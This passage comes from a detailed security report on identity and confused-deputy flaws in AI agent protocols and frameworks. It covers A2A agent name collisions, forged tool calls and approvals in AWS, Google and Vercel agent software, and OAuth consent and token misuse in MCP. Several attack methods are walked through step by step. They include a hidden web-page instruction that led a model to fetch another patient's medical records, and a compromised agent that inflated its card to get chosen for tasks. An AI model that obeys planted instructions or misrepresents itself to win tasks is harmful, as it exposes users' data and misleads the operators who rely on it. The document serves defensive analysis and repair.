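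Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, whereas A2A connects agents to each other, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains.

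### Agent Cards

An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, a list of skills and at least one web address where the agent takes requests. It describes the name as "human readable" and gives "Recipe Agent" as an example. Tasks, messages and skills have identifiers, but version 1.0 of the protocol defines none for the agent itself, and two agents may use the same name.

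A client can find a card at a standard location on the agent's website, in a catalogue, or in settings that the client's operator wrote. In 2025, the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page noted that the protocol had no standard interface for catalogues. There was still no standard registry in August 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). The client may then verify a signature on the card, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes. It then picks an address it can use and sends its request there.

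No step in this sequence depends on the agent's name. But a host, a program that works with several agents, needs a short label for each one. It may keep a table of connections, or give its language model a separate tool for contacting each agent. Each agent's card already contains a name, which makes a convenient label.

### First match and last registered

Suppose a company's host has admitted two agents. A belongs to the company's payment provider and has the name "payments". B is a translation agent from a small supplier, who later changes the name on B's card to "payments" as well. The host then takes three steps:

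1. Register "payments" at a.example.
2. Register "payments" at b.example.
3. Send the March invoices to "payments".

If the host uses first-match resolution, it searches its list from the top and stops at the first agent with the right name, so the invoices go to A. If it uses last-registered resolution, it keeps one entry per name, so step 2 overwrites the entry from step 1 and the invoices go to B. Swapping steps 1 and 2 reverses both results.

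The company meant A, and nobody tampered with its request. The host's connection to b.example can be encrypted and have a genuine certificate, because b.example really is B's address. The host is the confused deputy, making the same error as the payments gate did with message 3. It chooses a name, then delivers to an address that belongs to someone else. B therefore gets invoices it has no right to.

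*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a client was connected to two MCP servers, one honest and one run by an attacker, that offered a payment tool under the same name. The client repeated one payment task 100 times in each set-up. When it used the first matching tool, the attacker's tool ran every time if the attacker's server came first and never ran if the honest server did. When the client scored the tools by their descriptions, the attacker's tool ran all 100 times if it had the more reassuring description. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, the attacker's tool ran 52 times.

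The repetitions add little here, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time and 52 is about what a coin toss would produce. Anbiaee and colleagues also caution that their test does not apply directly to A2A, which connects agents to agents and would need a different test set-up.

### Tests of seven implementations

The main evidence about A2A comes from Adithyan Arun Kumar's *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Kumar, an independent security researcher, traced the card's name through the code of seven open-source implementations, from registration to when the host sends a task. Each test used a fixed revision of the code and two agents with the same name, a trusted A and a less trusted B. It requested A by name and recorded which agent's connection the host used. All traffic stayed within the test program or went to servers on the same machine.

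| Implementation | What the host made from the card's name | How it handled the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK), Python 2.8.0 | An agent's name in a tree of agents | First match, after a warning |
| Google ADK, TypeScript 2.0.0 | A simplified name in a tree of agents | First match |
| BeeAI Framework 0.1.83 | A tool for handing over work | First match |
| UiPath LangChain 0.17.3 | A tool for contacting the agent | Last registered |
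| Mozilla Any-Agent 1.18.0 | A tool for contacting the agent | Last registered, after a warning |
| AutoDev 2.4.1 | An entry in a table of connections | Last registered |
| Solace Agent Mesh 1.28.8 | A registry entry, a message topic and a queue | Both agents share one route |

The first six sent the request through B's connection and never used A's. Under first-match resolution, B wins only if it comes before A, so six results out of six show that B can win but do not give a success rate.

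Solace Agent Mesh instead passes messages through a broker, a separate program that holds them in queues until the recipients collect them. It built each agent's route from its name, so A and B shared a route. Kumar did not run a full broker but confirmed that the host published the request to the shared route. Depending on the queue's settings and access rules, B might receive the message, wait as a standby or stop A from receiving it.

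To check that the name was the cause, Kumar also tested two paths in A2A's own sample code. Both sent the request to B when the names matched and to A when B had a different name. When the host rejected duplicate names, it sent nothing to either agent. AutoDev passed a similar check with different names. The tests of UiPath and BeeAI did not include this comparison, so the evidence for them is the recorded connection and a reading of the code.

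The Google results should be read with more caution, because the tests supplied the duplicate names by hand and Google's Python documentation tells developers who create an agent directly to give it a unique name. A remote agent's operator can influence the local name only through helper functions that load agents from a registry and copy the name from the card. Kumar found this route in the code but did not show that someone with few permissions could add or change the necessary record in a real Google Cloud project.

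The results apply to the tested revisions, most of which Kumar retrieved on 9 September 2026, and later versions may behave differently. The paper reports no fixes or replies from the projects.

### Five conditions for an attack

An attacker cannot exploit a shared name from anywhere on the internet. According to Kumar, a breach of confidentiality or integrity requires all of the following:

1. **The host has admitted both agents.** A and B share a registry, a set of tools, a workflow or a broker. Copying A's name does not get B admitted.
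2. **The attacker controls B's name.** The attacker either runs B or has broken into it, and can publish a new card.
3. **B wins the collision.** It comes first under first-match resolution or last under last-registered resolution, or has access to the shared queue.
4. **Something later selects an agent by name.** This could be a user, a workflow or a language model. A client that always sends to a fixed address is safe.
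5. **A has rights that B lacks.** If both may see the same data and do the same work, the host may only get a wrong or missing answer.

These conditions can all hold in a marketplace of agents or a system shared with business partners, where a company admits agents it does not trust equally. The second condition also makes a review at admission less useful, because B could join under an honest name, pass the review and then take the name "payments" when the host next fetches its card.

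The names may not need to match exactly. Some frameworks simplify a name before using it, for example because a tool's name cannot contain spaces. "Payments Agent" and "payments-agent" could then become the same label, much as different display names could match one entry in OpenClaw's Discord list.

### What B received, and what it did not

In the six client-style implementations, B received a request that the host meant for A. In real use, such a request could contain prompts, parts of documents and the earlier conversation. If only A was entitled to that material, sending it to B is a breach of confidentiality, even if B gains no further access. B could also answer in A's place.

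Kumar tested separately for more serious consequences, beginning with stolen credentials. In the tests of both Google kits, BeeAI, Any-Agent and AutoDev, no credential specific to A reached B. A host usually keeps an agent's address and credentials together, so choosing B by mistake also selects B's credentials. Two of the five results are weaker than the others because the AutoDev code had no setting for separate credentials and BeeAI rebuilt the selected agent without its original connection settings. UiPath sent a credential shared by the whole host to a proxy, but the test did not show that B received it.

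Solace could expose more because its host attaches the caller's configuration to each request, and that configuration may include the caller's identity, permissions or tokens for acting on the caller's behalf. B would get these only if the company had put them in the configuration and B could read the shared queue.

Kumar also found no case in which B could directly use one of A's tools, or in which the name collision alone caused a privileged action. With UiPath and BeeAI, B's answer did reach a model with access to one of the host's own tools, and the model then used the tool. But this model was a script written to do that, so the result shows only that B could attempt a prompt injection through its answer. It doesn't show that a real model would follow the injected instructions.

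Kumar looked for affected software and kept only implementations that had the fault, so "seven out of seven" does not measure how common the fault is in A2A software. A GitHub search for the exact line that stores a connection under the card's name returned 100 matching files in 83 repositories. These included tutorials and copies of the same sample, and Kumar did not count how many were in use. At least six paths in A2A's own samples contained the pattern, which probably helped it spread, since developers often start from official examples.

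### Implementations that kept the agents apart

Kumar also reviewed seven implementations in which a duplicate name did not silently divert a task. They fall into three groups.

In Agno, the operator gives each agent an identifier, and the host uses that identifier, not the name on the agent's card, to choose the recipient. B can therefore take any name without affecting where A's tasks go.

The TypeScript version of the Strands Agents SDK still uses names but rejects duplicates, including names that become the same after simplification. Google's Java and Go kits also reject duplicates and have the developer choose a local name for each remote agent. This made them safer than Google's kits for the other two languages.

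If the host rejects duplicate names, an agent that takes another's name may stop it from starting. The host also has to treat the conflict as an error. If it discards the later card and carries on, an attacker who registered first keeps the name and receives the tasks, as under first-match resolution. Logging a warning is no better. The Python kit logged the duplicate and then called B.

The python-a2a library adds a suffix to the later name, so neither connection overwrites the other. The host might label the two agents "payments" and "payments-2". But Kumar points out that such labels can be unstable. If B registers first after a restart, it could become "payments", and an old rule that routes invoices to that name would then send them to the wrong agent.

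### Why signing a card does not make its name unique

An Agent Card can include digital signatures, and version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to produce and check them. The AG2 framework's *card signing* documentation notes that a signature stays with the card when a client stores it or a registry passes it on. TLS protects only the connection over which the card arrived. Signing therefore helps against someone who copies A's card and replaces the address, as long as the client knows A's key.

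B can write "payments" on its own card and sign it with its own key, without altering A's card. The host then has two validly signed cards with the same name. The signature does not change the fact that B chose its own name, as Mallory chose the email address in her Entra token. A signature on a single card cannot make names unique. For that, someone would have to keep a list of all names in use and refuse duplicates.

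Like the payments gate, the client needs a record of keys kept outside the sender's control. In Ghumare's sample code, the signature's header contains a web address for the public key, so B's card could point to B's own key. Ghumare therefore treats the signature as evidence that nobody has changed the card, and leaves it to the client to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

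A host that recorded A's key when it admitted A can tell the two cards apart, but it must also use that key when it sends the task. If it verifies both signatures and then stores each connection under the name on the card, B can still replace A.

### Protocol, framework or deployer

Kumar divides responsibility among the protocol, the frameworks that implement it and the companies that deploy them.

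The protocol provides no stable identifier for an agent and no rule for handling duplicate names. In 2025, a contributor pointed out in issue 1014 on A2A's public tracker that names were not guaranteed to be unique and could change with a company's branding, and proposed a persistent identifier. The revision of the specification that Kumar examined in September 2026 still had none. However, A2A does not specify that hosts should route by name, and Agno follows the protocol without doing so.

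The frameworks are responsible for the faulty lookup. Each had enough information to tell A from B, such as their different web addresses, but discarded it and used a label that B could change. This seems the most direct cause, because developers can fix the lookup in a framework without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

Companies that deploy the frameworks decide which agents may join, who may change a card and who may read a broker's queues. They can reduce the risk by keeping less trusted agents on a separate host. But an operator could enter both addresses correctly and have no reason to expect the software to confuse them, so it would be unfair to call the fault a simple misconfiguration.

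Adding an identifier to the card would not solve the problem by itself. *AgentCard* (2026), a proposed internet standard separate from A2A, treats the name as a display label and requires each agent to generate an identifier with a random part. Two honest agents are very unlikely to generate the same identifier, but B could copy A's from A's published card. Kumar gives the same warning about any identifier that an agent claims for itself. The host has to tie the identifier to something B cannot copy, such as A's private key or control of A's web address.

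### Routing by an identifier the host controls

The repair that Kumar recommends is for the host or its registry to keep an identifier for each agent from the time the operator admits it. In the invoice example, the host's records might look like this:

| Identifier | Address | Name on the card |
|---|---|---|
| agent-17 | a.example | payments |
| agent-42 | b.example | payments |

The company's rule sends invoices to agent-17. If B changes its name, only the last column changes, and the order of registration no longer matters. The host selects credentials after choosing the identifier, so it can't attach A's credentials to a request for B. A system with a broker has to name its queues by identifier too, or the two agents could still share a route.

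A2A allows several agents to share one web address and uses an extra value, called the tenant, to direct requests among them. A host that records only the address could confuse two agents from the same supplier, so hosts need to record the tenant too.

When a host updates a card, a new description or display name is harmless to this kind of routing, but a new address or signing key could mean that someone else has taken over. Kumar advises hosts to refuse an update that unexpectedly changes the identity they recorded. An agent that has moved for a good reason would then need the operator's approval.

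The operator can also choose the wrong agent at the start. If the operator searches a catalogue for "payments" and picks B's card, the host will send every invoice to B. Getting A's address from the contract with the payment provider would avoid this mistake. OpenClaw had the same problem when it looked up permanent Slack identifiers by display name.

People and language models will still refer to agents by name. When a name matches two agents, the host can ask the user which one they mean, or it can use a local nickname that only the operator can change. It should not choose by list order.

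With stable identifiers, the host would deliver each task to the agent the model chose, but the model could still choose the wrong one. Kumar cites an experiment by the security firm LevelBlue in which a compromised agent exaggerated its abilities on its card so that a model would choose it for tasks. To keep the invoices from B, the company also needs a rule, enforced outside the model, that only agent-17 may receive them.

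## Tool calls that state their own origin: AWS, Google and Vercel

Messages also travel inside a single agent, from the language model to the software that runs its tools. That software needs to check whether an instruction came from the model. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi reported at the Black Hat security conference that products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel did not check this properly. An attacker could supply an instruction that looked like the model's, and the software would run the tool. Ingber and Ivgi call the pattern CoreBreak.

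### From the model's answer to the tool

The Hacker News (2026) describes the normal sequence:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a list of tools.
2. If the model decides to use a tool, it returns a tool call, a structured instruction containing the tool's name and arguments.
3. The software runs the tool with those arguments.

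The result then goes back to the model, which may answer the user or call another tool.

The software keeps the conversation as a list of messages. Each message contains blocks, which may hold text, a tool call or a tool's result. A label marks the type of each block, but anyone who can write to the list can write the label too. If a caller C sends a block in the form of a call t from the model M, then in the notation of Lampson and colleagues the software has received

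C says (M says t)

It needs other evidence to conclude that M says t. The affected products proceeded without that evidence, but an attacker needed a different starting position for each one.

| Product | Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | A login to the harness | On AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
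| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | A way to add or change events in the session history | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| The same kit, in resumable mode | No CVE number | None published | A way to submit a user message containing a tool call | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel harness for Codex | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Code already running in the sandbox | Version 1.0.29, 10 July |
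| Vercel harness for OpenCode | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | Code already running in the sandbox | Version 1.0.28, 10 July |

In every case the attacker could reach only the tools the agent already had. The vendors do not say in their notices whether anyone used the flaws before they were fixed, and Ingber and Ivgi have not published their demonstration code.

### AgentCore: a tool call written by the caller

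AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. In its managed version, called the harness, AWS runs the sequence above and the customer chooses the model and tools. Callers log in and send a list of messages to the InvokeHarness interface. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool call, the harness could run the named tool without calling the model.

Suppose a shop lets customers log in to such an agent. The agent has a refund tool, and its system prompt limits refunds to 50. If a customer asks for 5,000, the model refuses. But the customer could instead send a message containing a refund call for 5,000. The harness would find a tool call at the end of the conversation, treat step 2 as finished and go on to step 3. The login would correctly identify the customer, but it would not show whether the customer or the model had written the call.

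Whether the harness is a confused deputy here depends on what the customer was entitled to make it do. AWS's *Security and access controls* says that anyone who passes the login can reach all the tools on the harness, and that the shop is responsible for deciding whom to let in. By that standard, the customer already had access to the refund tool. But the shop was relying on the model to limit refunds, and AWS's bulletin describes the flaw as a way around the model and its "associated security controls". The flaw would have posed much less risk to a company whose only caller was its own trusted software.

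AWS now rejects any tool call in the last message of a request before the harness can act on it. Customers did not have to install anything.

The harness also had to keep supporting tools that run on the caller's own computer. For these, the harness sends the model's call to the caller, who runs the function and returns the result. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, AWS's documentation in August had the caller send back both the call and the result. The harness therefore relied on the caller for a record of its own model's calls. AWS now has the harness store the call in the session. The caller returns only the result, and the harness rejects any result that doesn't match a stored call.

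The check on tool calls doesn't cover other fields in the request. AWS doesn't restrict the model configuration, so a caller who may set it can switch the harness to a different model or provider. A model under the caller's control could then presumably produce the refund call, and the harness would accept it as a model's answer. AWS advises customers with untrusted callers to remove these settings from requests or allow only approved values.

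### The shortcut that remains in Strands

Ingber and Ivgi say the AgentCore harness uses Strands, an open-source AWS toolkit for building agents. The Python version of Strands contains the same shortcut, which its developers added deliberately. Its release notes list "skip model invocation when latest message contains ToolUse" among the new features.

This has a legitimate use. An agent may stop between steps 2 and 3, for example to wait for a person, and resume later. The model has already made its decision, so running the model again would waste time and might produce a different answer. Resuming is safe as long as the agent itself stored the message it resumes from.

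In April 2026 a contributor warned that an outsider could insert a tool call and proposed removing the shortcut. The maintainers closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code on 5 August. AWS told Ingber and Ivgi that this behaviour was the customer's responsibility. AWS has published no separate CVE or patch for Strands, but it added a warning to the documentation.

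That warning, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, tells developers to build the message history from their own application and keep callers from shaping it. An application may be exposed if it accepts structured messages or loads a history that outsiders can edit. One that accepts only plain text from its users is not exposed, because text does not become a tool call.

AWS reasonably argues that a toolkit cannot determine where an application got its messages. But the code just above the shortcut restores a tool call that the agent stored before an interruption, so Strands can already recognise some of its own calls. The managed harness now uses a stored record for tools that run on the caller's side. Limiting the shortcut to stored calls would protect developers who have not read the warning, although it might break applications that save and reload histories in their own way.

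Developers who must accept a history from callers can remove tool calls from its end. They have to repeat this until the last message contains none, because the message before a deleted one may also contain a tool call. Strands Agents warns that a forged tool *result* elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model about what a tool returned.

Customers can also run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, the service underneath the harness. AWS says Runtime offers "no server-side protection" against inserted tool calls, so those customers must either check that a user's prompt is plain text or reject or remove any tool calls in it.

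### Google: an approval for a different call

Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers mark a tool as needing confirmation. When the model calls the tool, the kit waits for a person to approve the call. Google's documentation uses a reimbursement tool as an example.

Suppose the model asks to reimburse an employee 100. The kit records the call in the session history and waits for a manager. An attacker who can add events to that history writes an approval for the reimbursement tool with the amount changed to 10,000. The vulnerable versions ran the tool with the attacker's amount. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists three things the kit failed to verify:

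- that the tool belonged to the agent that was running;
- that the tool required confirmation;
- that the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original call.

The third check would have stopped the changed amount. Without the second, a forged approval could start a tool that never requires approval and that the model had not called. Version 2.5.0 makes all three checks. Before that, as trackr.live points out, a company's record of an approval could not prove that the agent had carried out the approved action.

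None of the three checks establishes who gave the approval. ServiceNow's agent had a similar weakness, because it accepted a confirmation from the same outsider who had made the request. An application built with Google's kit must still check that an approval comes from the logged-in session of someone entitled to give it.

The new comparison also relies on an accurate history. An attacker with free access to the stored events could presumably forge both the original call and the approval. A second fix in version 2.5.0 blocked one way to forge a call. In resumable mode, which lets a paused agent continue, the kit accepted tool calls in user messages and could run them. It recorded the user as the author of these messages, so it could have used that record to refuse the calls. It now rejects tool calls in any message from a user. According to Ingber and Ivgi, Google gave this flaw no CVE number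 because resumable mode is off by default.

Google rated the forged approval 9.3, assuming that an attacker needs no account. That is true of only some applications, because each developer decides who can write to the session history.

Version 2.5.0 is no longer safe. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) reproduces a notice of 9 September about a separate flaw in versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0. If a common testing tool was also installed, someone without an account could run any code through the kit's web interface. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 2.7.0. The kit has since reached version 2.15.1.

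### Vercel: a trusted name on the command line

Vercel's flaws involved programs running on the same machine. Its harness packages connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes running unfamiliar code less risky. Some tools, such as those that look up passwords or publish a new version of a website, stay outside on the host. A relay program passes requests from the sandbox to these tools.

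The relay had to distinguish the agent's helper script from everything else in the sandbox. On Linux, it accepted a request if the requesting process's command line included the helper's file path. Whoever starts a process chooses its command line, so this was another self-asserted field. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, a malicious software package or build script could exploit this check to call the host's tools without any request from the model.

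The attacker first needed code running inside the sandbox, which helps explain the lower severity score. But coding agents regularly download packages and run build scripts, and a sandbox is supposed to contain the damage if any of that code is malicious. The relay let malicious code use tools outside the sandbox.

The repaired relay checks for a short-lived permission instead of looking at the command line. When the model calls a tool, the software around the model creates a permission for that tool with exactly that input. The relay accepts one matching request and then discards the permission. Hostile code might still send its request before the real helper does, but it would have to copy a call the model had just made.

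The public records of these flaws contain mistakes that could mislead someone installing the updates. NVD's description of the Codex flaw mistakenly names the OpenCode package. *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, correctly gives 1.0.28 as the first safe version of the OpenCode package, but The Hacker News reports that the structured data in the OpenCode record lists a different version.

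Vercel had already fixed a related problem in June, when it strengthened its main toolkit against approvals forged by the user's own software. The toolkit can now protect approvals with a message authentication code, but only if the developer turns this on. Vercel credited Anthropic's security team and its AI model Claude with finding the problem.

### Why filters on the model did not help

Many safeguards for agents act on the model or its answers, such as system prompts that set out what to refuse and filters that check answers for dangerous requests. In the AgentCore attack, the forged call entered at step 3, so there was no answer to filter, and a more careful model would have made no difference. The same was true of hostile code in Vercel's sandbox. In the reimbursement example the model did run, but a filter would have had only a harmless request for 100 to check.

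A rule enforced at the tool still applies to forged calls. For example, a refund tool that refuses amounts over 50 will block a larger refund whether the call was forged or a customer talked the model into making it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a written policy before running it, and passing the original user's identity to that check. AWS offers a gateway that can do this for tools connected through it.

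Customers can also put a gateway in front of the whole agent, but AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that the gateway provides no protection if callers can reach the agent directly. Customers have to configure the agent to accept requests only from the gateway.

To detect the attack, trackr.live suggests searching an agent's logs for tools that ran without an earlier call to the model in the same turn. Because the model normally runs again after a tool returns its result, a search for turns with no model call at all would miss the attack. Missing log entries can make an ordinary tool call look forged.

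### A patient number supplied by the model

Even when a check confirms that the model wrote a tool call, the user may not be authorized to get what the call requests. The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant to demonstrate this. John Doe logs in to the website as patient 1 and asks the assistant about his records. The assistant has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's medical history.

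John asks for the history of patient 2. The model puts 2 into the tool call, and the tool returns that patient's records. John's login to the website identifies him as patient 1, but the tool doesn't check the login. It uses its own database access to look up whatever number the model supplies, and that number came from John's message.

Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt telling the model to open only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when John gave the assistant a web page with a hidden instruction to fetch patient 2's history, the model complied and the tool again returned the records. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. A newer model might have ignored the instruction, but the tool would still have depended on the model to supply the right patient number every time.

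Let u be the patient identified by the login and p the number in the tool call. The original tool returned the record of p without looking at u. Quarkslab gives two repairs:

1. Return the record of p only if p = u.
2. Remove p from the tool and always return the record of u.

With the first repair, the tool rejects the model's request for patient 2. The second doesn't let the model choose a patient number, so neither its own mistake nor any text it reads can make it request the wrong record. The second is simpler when users only need their own records. A doctor needs to name a patient, so a tool for doctors has to keep p and check it against a list of the patients u may see. In both repairs, ordinary code must take u from the login.

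That requires the login to reach the tool, which does not always happen. AWS explains that when a company's software calls the AgentCore harness with ordinary AWS credentials, the harness does not pass the individual user's identity to its tools. If a hospital's website calls it that way for every patient, the tools can't tell one patient from another. Using a signed login token for each user avoids this.

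AgentCore Runtime can also take a user identifier from a separate field in the request, but it does not verify the value. AWS advises companies to fill in that field from the authenticated login and never from a value the client chose. Companies must also keep their own record of which session belongs to which user, because AgentCore does not enforce that link. Otherwise John might be able to continue patient 2's conversation by supplying its session identifier.

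Other arguments can cause similar trouble. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes a flaw in a Strands tool that sends web requests. Operators could restrict a credential to a list of approved websites, but the tool also let the model choose a proxy (an intermediate server), which the list did not cover.

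## Tokens and consent meant for another party: the Model Context Protocol

Many of the tools an agent calls run on servers that other organisations operate. Agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A server often uses a token issued with the user's approval to determine whose data it may open. But one program can gain access through the approval a user gave to another, and a token issued for one server can also work at a different one.

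### Clients, servers and OAuth

An application such as a chat assistant or code editor contains an MCP client, which requests a list of tools from each server and sends it the model's tool calls. Some servers run on the user's computer. Others are remote, and anyone who can reach their web address can try to connect.

Remote servers can control access with OAuth, the permission standard that applications used to reach users' mailboxes in the Entra cases. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to read her calendar. The assistant is the client, the calendar server holds the data, and an authorization server logs Alice in and issues tokens.

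1. The client registers with the authorization server and gets a client ID. It also supplies a redirect address, to which the authorization server will send its answer.
2. The client opens Alice's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID and the redirect address.
3. Alice logs in. A consent screen shows which client wants access and to what, and she approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code.
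5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to its requests to the calendar server.

Anyone who intercepts the code might try to exchange it before the client does. A safeguard called PKCE makes this harder. The client creates a secret before step 2 and puts only a value derived from it in the link. In step 5 the client must present the secret itself, which a thief who has only the code cannot do.

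The authorization server's work ends when it issues the token. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the MCP server still has to validate the token, check whom it was issued for and apply its own rules.

### Five revisions in under two years

MCP began as a way to connect tools on a user's own machine, and its first version did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules that followed in 2025. The change list for the protocol's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers the most recent rules.

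| Revision | Main changes to access control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | Introduces OAuth for remote servers |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| November 2025 | Prefers a new way to identify clients, the metadata document, to open registration |
| July 2026 | Removes sessions, deprecates open registration and ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them |

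Open registration, which the specification calls dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself automatically in step 1. This suits a protocol in which any assistant may connect to any server, because nobody has to set up each connection in advance, but it also lets an attacker register a client.

These rules bind only servers that use MCP's authorization scheme. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the November revision, makes that scheme optional.

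### How remembered consent reaches a different client

Many companies had an authorization server long before MCP, and it usually does not accept open registration. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization servers and found only 27 that did (*When MCP Meets OAuth*). To make their services available to agents anyway, companies set up a proxy, which is an MCP server that lets any MCP client register and issues its own tokens. The proxy is registered with the company's older authorization server as a single client with one fixed ID.

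Suppose Alice keeps her accounts with an online bookkeeping service that has such a proxy. She connects her assistant, and the service asks whether the proxy may use her data. She agrees, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so it does not have to ask again. Mallory can now access the accounts as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the software then treats as true | Is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
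| 1 | Alice approves the proxy's fixed ID while connecting her assistant | Service: Alice has approved the proxy | Yes |
| 2 | Mallory registers a client with the proxy and gives her own redirect address | Proxy: this client receives its codes at that address | Yes |
| 3 | Mallory sends Alice a link that starts a login for Mallory's client, and Alice clicks it | Proxy: Alice wants to connect this client | No |
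| 4 | The proxy sends Alice's browser on to the service under the fixed ID. The service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen | Service: Alice has already approved the program that is asking | Only the proxy |
| 5 | The service sends the proxy a code | Proxy: Alice has approved Mallory's client | No |
| 6 | The proxy sends a code of its own to Mallory's address, and she exchanges it for a token | Proxy: Mallory's client acts for Alice | No |

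The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is the proxy, which has permission to read Alice's accounts and uses that permission for Mallory. PKCE does not help, because Mallory created the link and so chose the secret.

A user consents to a particular client. The service correctly records that Alice consented to the proxy, but it cannot see the clients behind the proxy. The proxy needs Alice's consent to Mallory's client before it gives Mallory a token. Nobody has asked Alice for that consent, but the proxy treats the service's answer as if it covered Mallory's client. Inckot's *Who's Driving?* describes the result as agent B inheriting agent A's consent.

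The guidance lists four conditions for the attack: the proxy uses a fixed ID, it accepts open registration, the service remembers consent, and the proxy does not obtain consent for each client. A proxy's operator may have little influence over the service's cookies but can always change the last condition. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before sending the user's browser to the service. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page. Alice would then see an unfamiliar request at step 3 and could refuse it.

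The page must show the client's name, the access it wants and its redirect address. With open registration, whoever registers a client chooses its name, so Mallory can give hers the name of Alice's assistant. The redirect address is more useful because the code will go there. But for an application on Alice's own computer, the address is usually "localhost", meaning the same machine, and a hostile program on that machine could also use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends an extra warning when a client has only localhost addresses.

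### When the attacker gives the consent

Obsidian Security found that an attack could still succeed when the proxy shows a consent page for each client. Mallory starts a login for her own client and approves the proxy's page herself. The proxy then redirects her browser to the bookkeeping service, but instead of following the link, she sends it to Alice. When Alice clicks it, she goes straight to the service and never sees the proxy's page. The service recognises her cookie and sends a code to the proxy, which then sends its own code to Mallory.

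This time the proxy did ask for consent to Mallory's client, but Mallory gave the approval it recorded, not the user whose consent it needed.

The fix ties each approval to the browser in which it was given. When someone approves a client, the proxy generates a random value for that login and stores a matching cookie in that person's browser. It accepts the service's answer only if the value and the cookie match when the browser returns. Alice's browser doesn't have Mallory's cookie, so the proxy rejects the answer. According to the guidance, the proxy must not set the cookie before the approval, because an attacker could then use a crafted link to skip the approval page.

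An attacker might still plant a cookie in Alice's browser. Websites under one domain can often set cookies for each other, so an attacker who controls a neglected site at old.example.com may be able to set one for mcp.example.com. The guidance requires the cookie's name to start with `__Host-`, which makes browsers reject cookies set this way.

Obsidian Security found the consent flaw in an MCP server run by Square, a payments company. The server had its own consent page, but an attacker could approve it and send the next link to a victim. If the victim had connected to the server before, one click gave the attacker access to data including transaction history and bank account details. Square first restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register. Clients registered before the change kept their old addresses, so the attack still worked through them.

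Obsidian Security reported the flaws to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies had fixed them by late September. MCP's June guidance already had a section on the confused deputy, and the November revision added explicit advice on these attacks.

The July 2026 revision goes further by discouraging open registration in favor of metadata documents. With these, a client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and redirect addresses. Mallory cannot publish a document at the address of the company that makes Alice's assistant, so she can no longer take over the assistant's identity by copying its name. She can publish one at her own address, though, and a proxy that accepts it still has to ask Alice about that client. When Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers, only 3 supported metadata documents.

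### A calendar token at the database

A login can go exactly as Alice intended and still produce a token that works in the wrong place. Suppose her company uses two MCP servers, one for calendars, which a small supplier runs, and one for a customer database. Both trust tokens from the company's authorization server. Her assistant has a token for each:

- T1, with subject Alice and audience https://calendar.example/mcp
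- T2, with subject Alice and audience https://database.example/mcp

A token's audience is its intended recipient, as in Entra's tokens. A server with address s should accept a token t only if the signature on t is valid, t has not expired, and audience(t) = s (the audience check).

| Token | Presented to | Without the audience check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Calendar | Accepted | Accepted |
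| T1 | Database | The database returns Alice's customer records | The database rejects it |
| T2 | Calendar | The calendar server accepts it and may pass it on to the database | The calendar server rejects it |

In the second row, the supplier presents the token it received from Alice's assistant to the database. The signature is genuine and the token identifies Alice, so a database that checks only those facts returns her records to the supplier. A database that also checks the audience refuses, because the audience is the calendar's address.

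The third row shows what the MCP guidance calls token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it to another service. The database's audience check cannot catch this, because T2's audience is the database. Suppose Mallory has stolen T2 but cannot connect to the database, which accepts connections only from the company's other servers. She presents T2 to the calendar server, which forwards it to the database over a connection the database accepts. The calendar server has to apply its own audience check to stop her.

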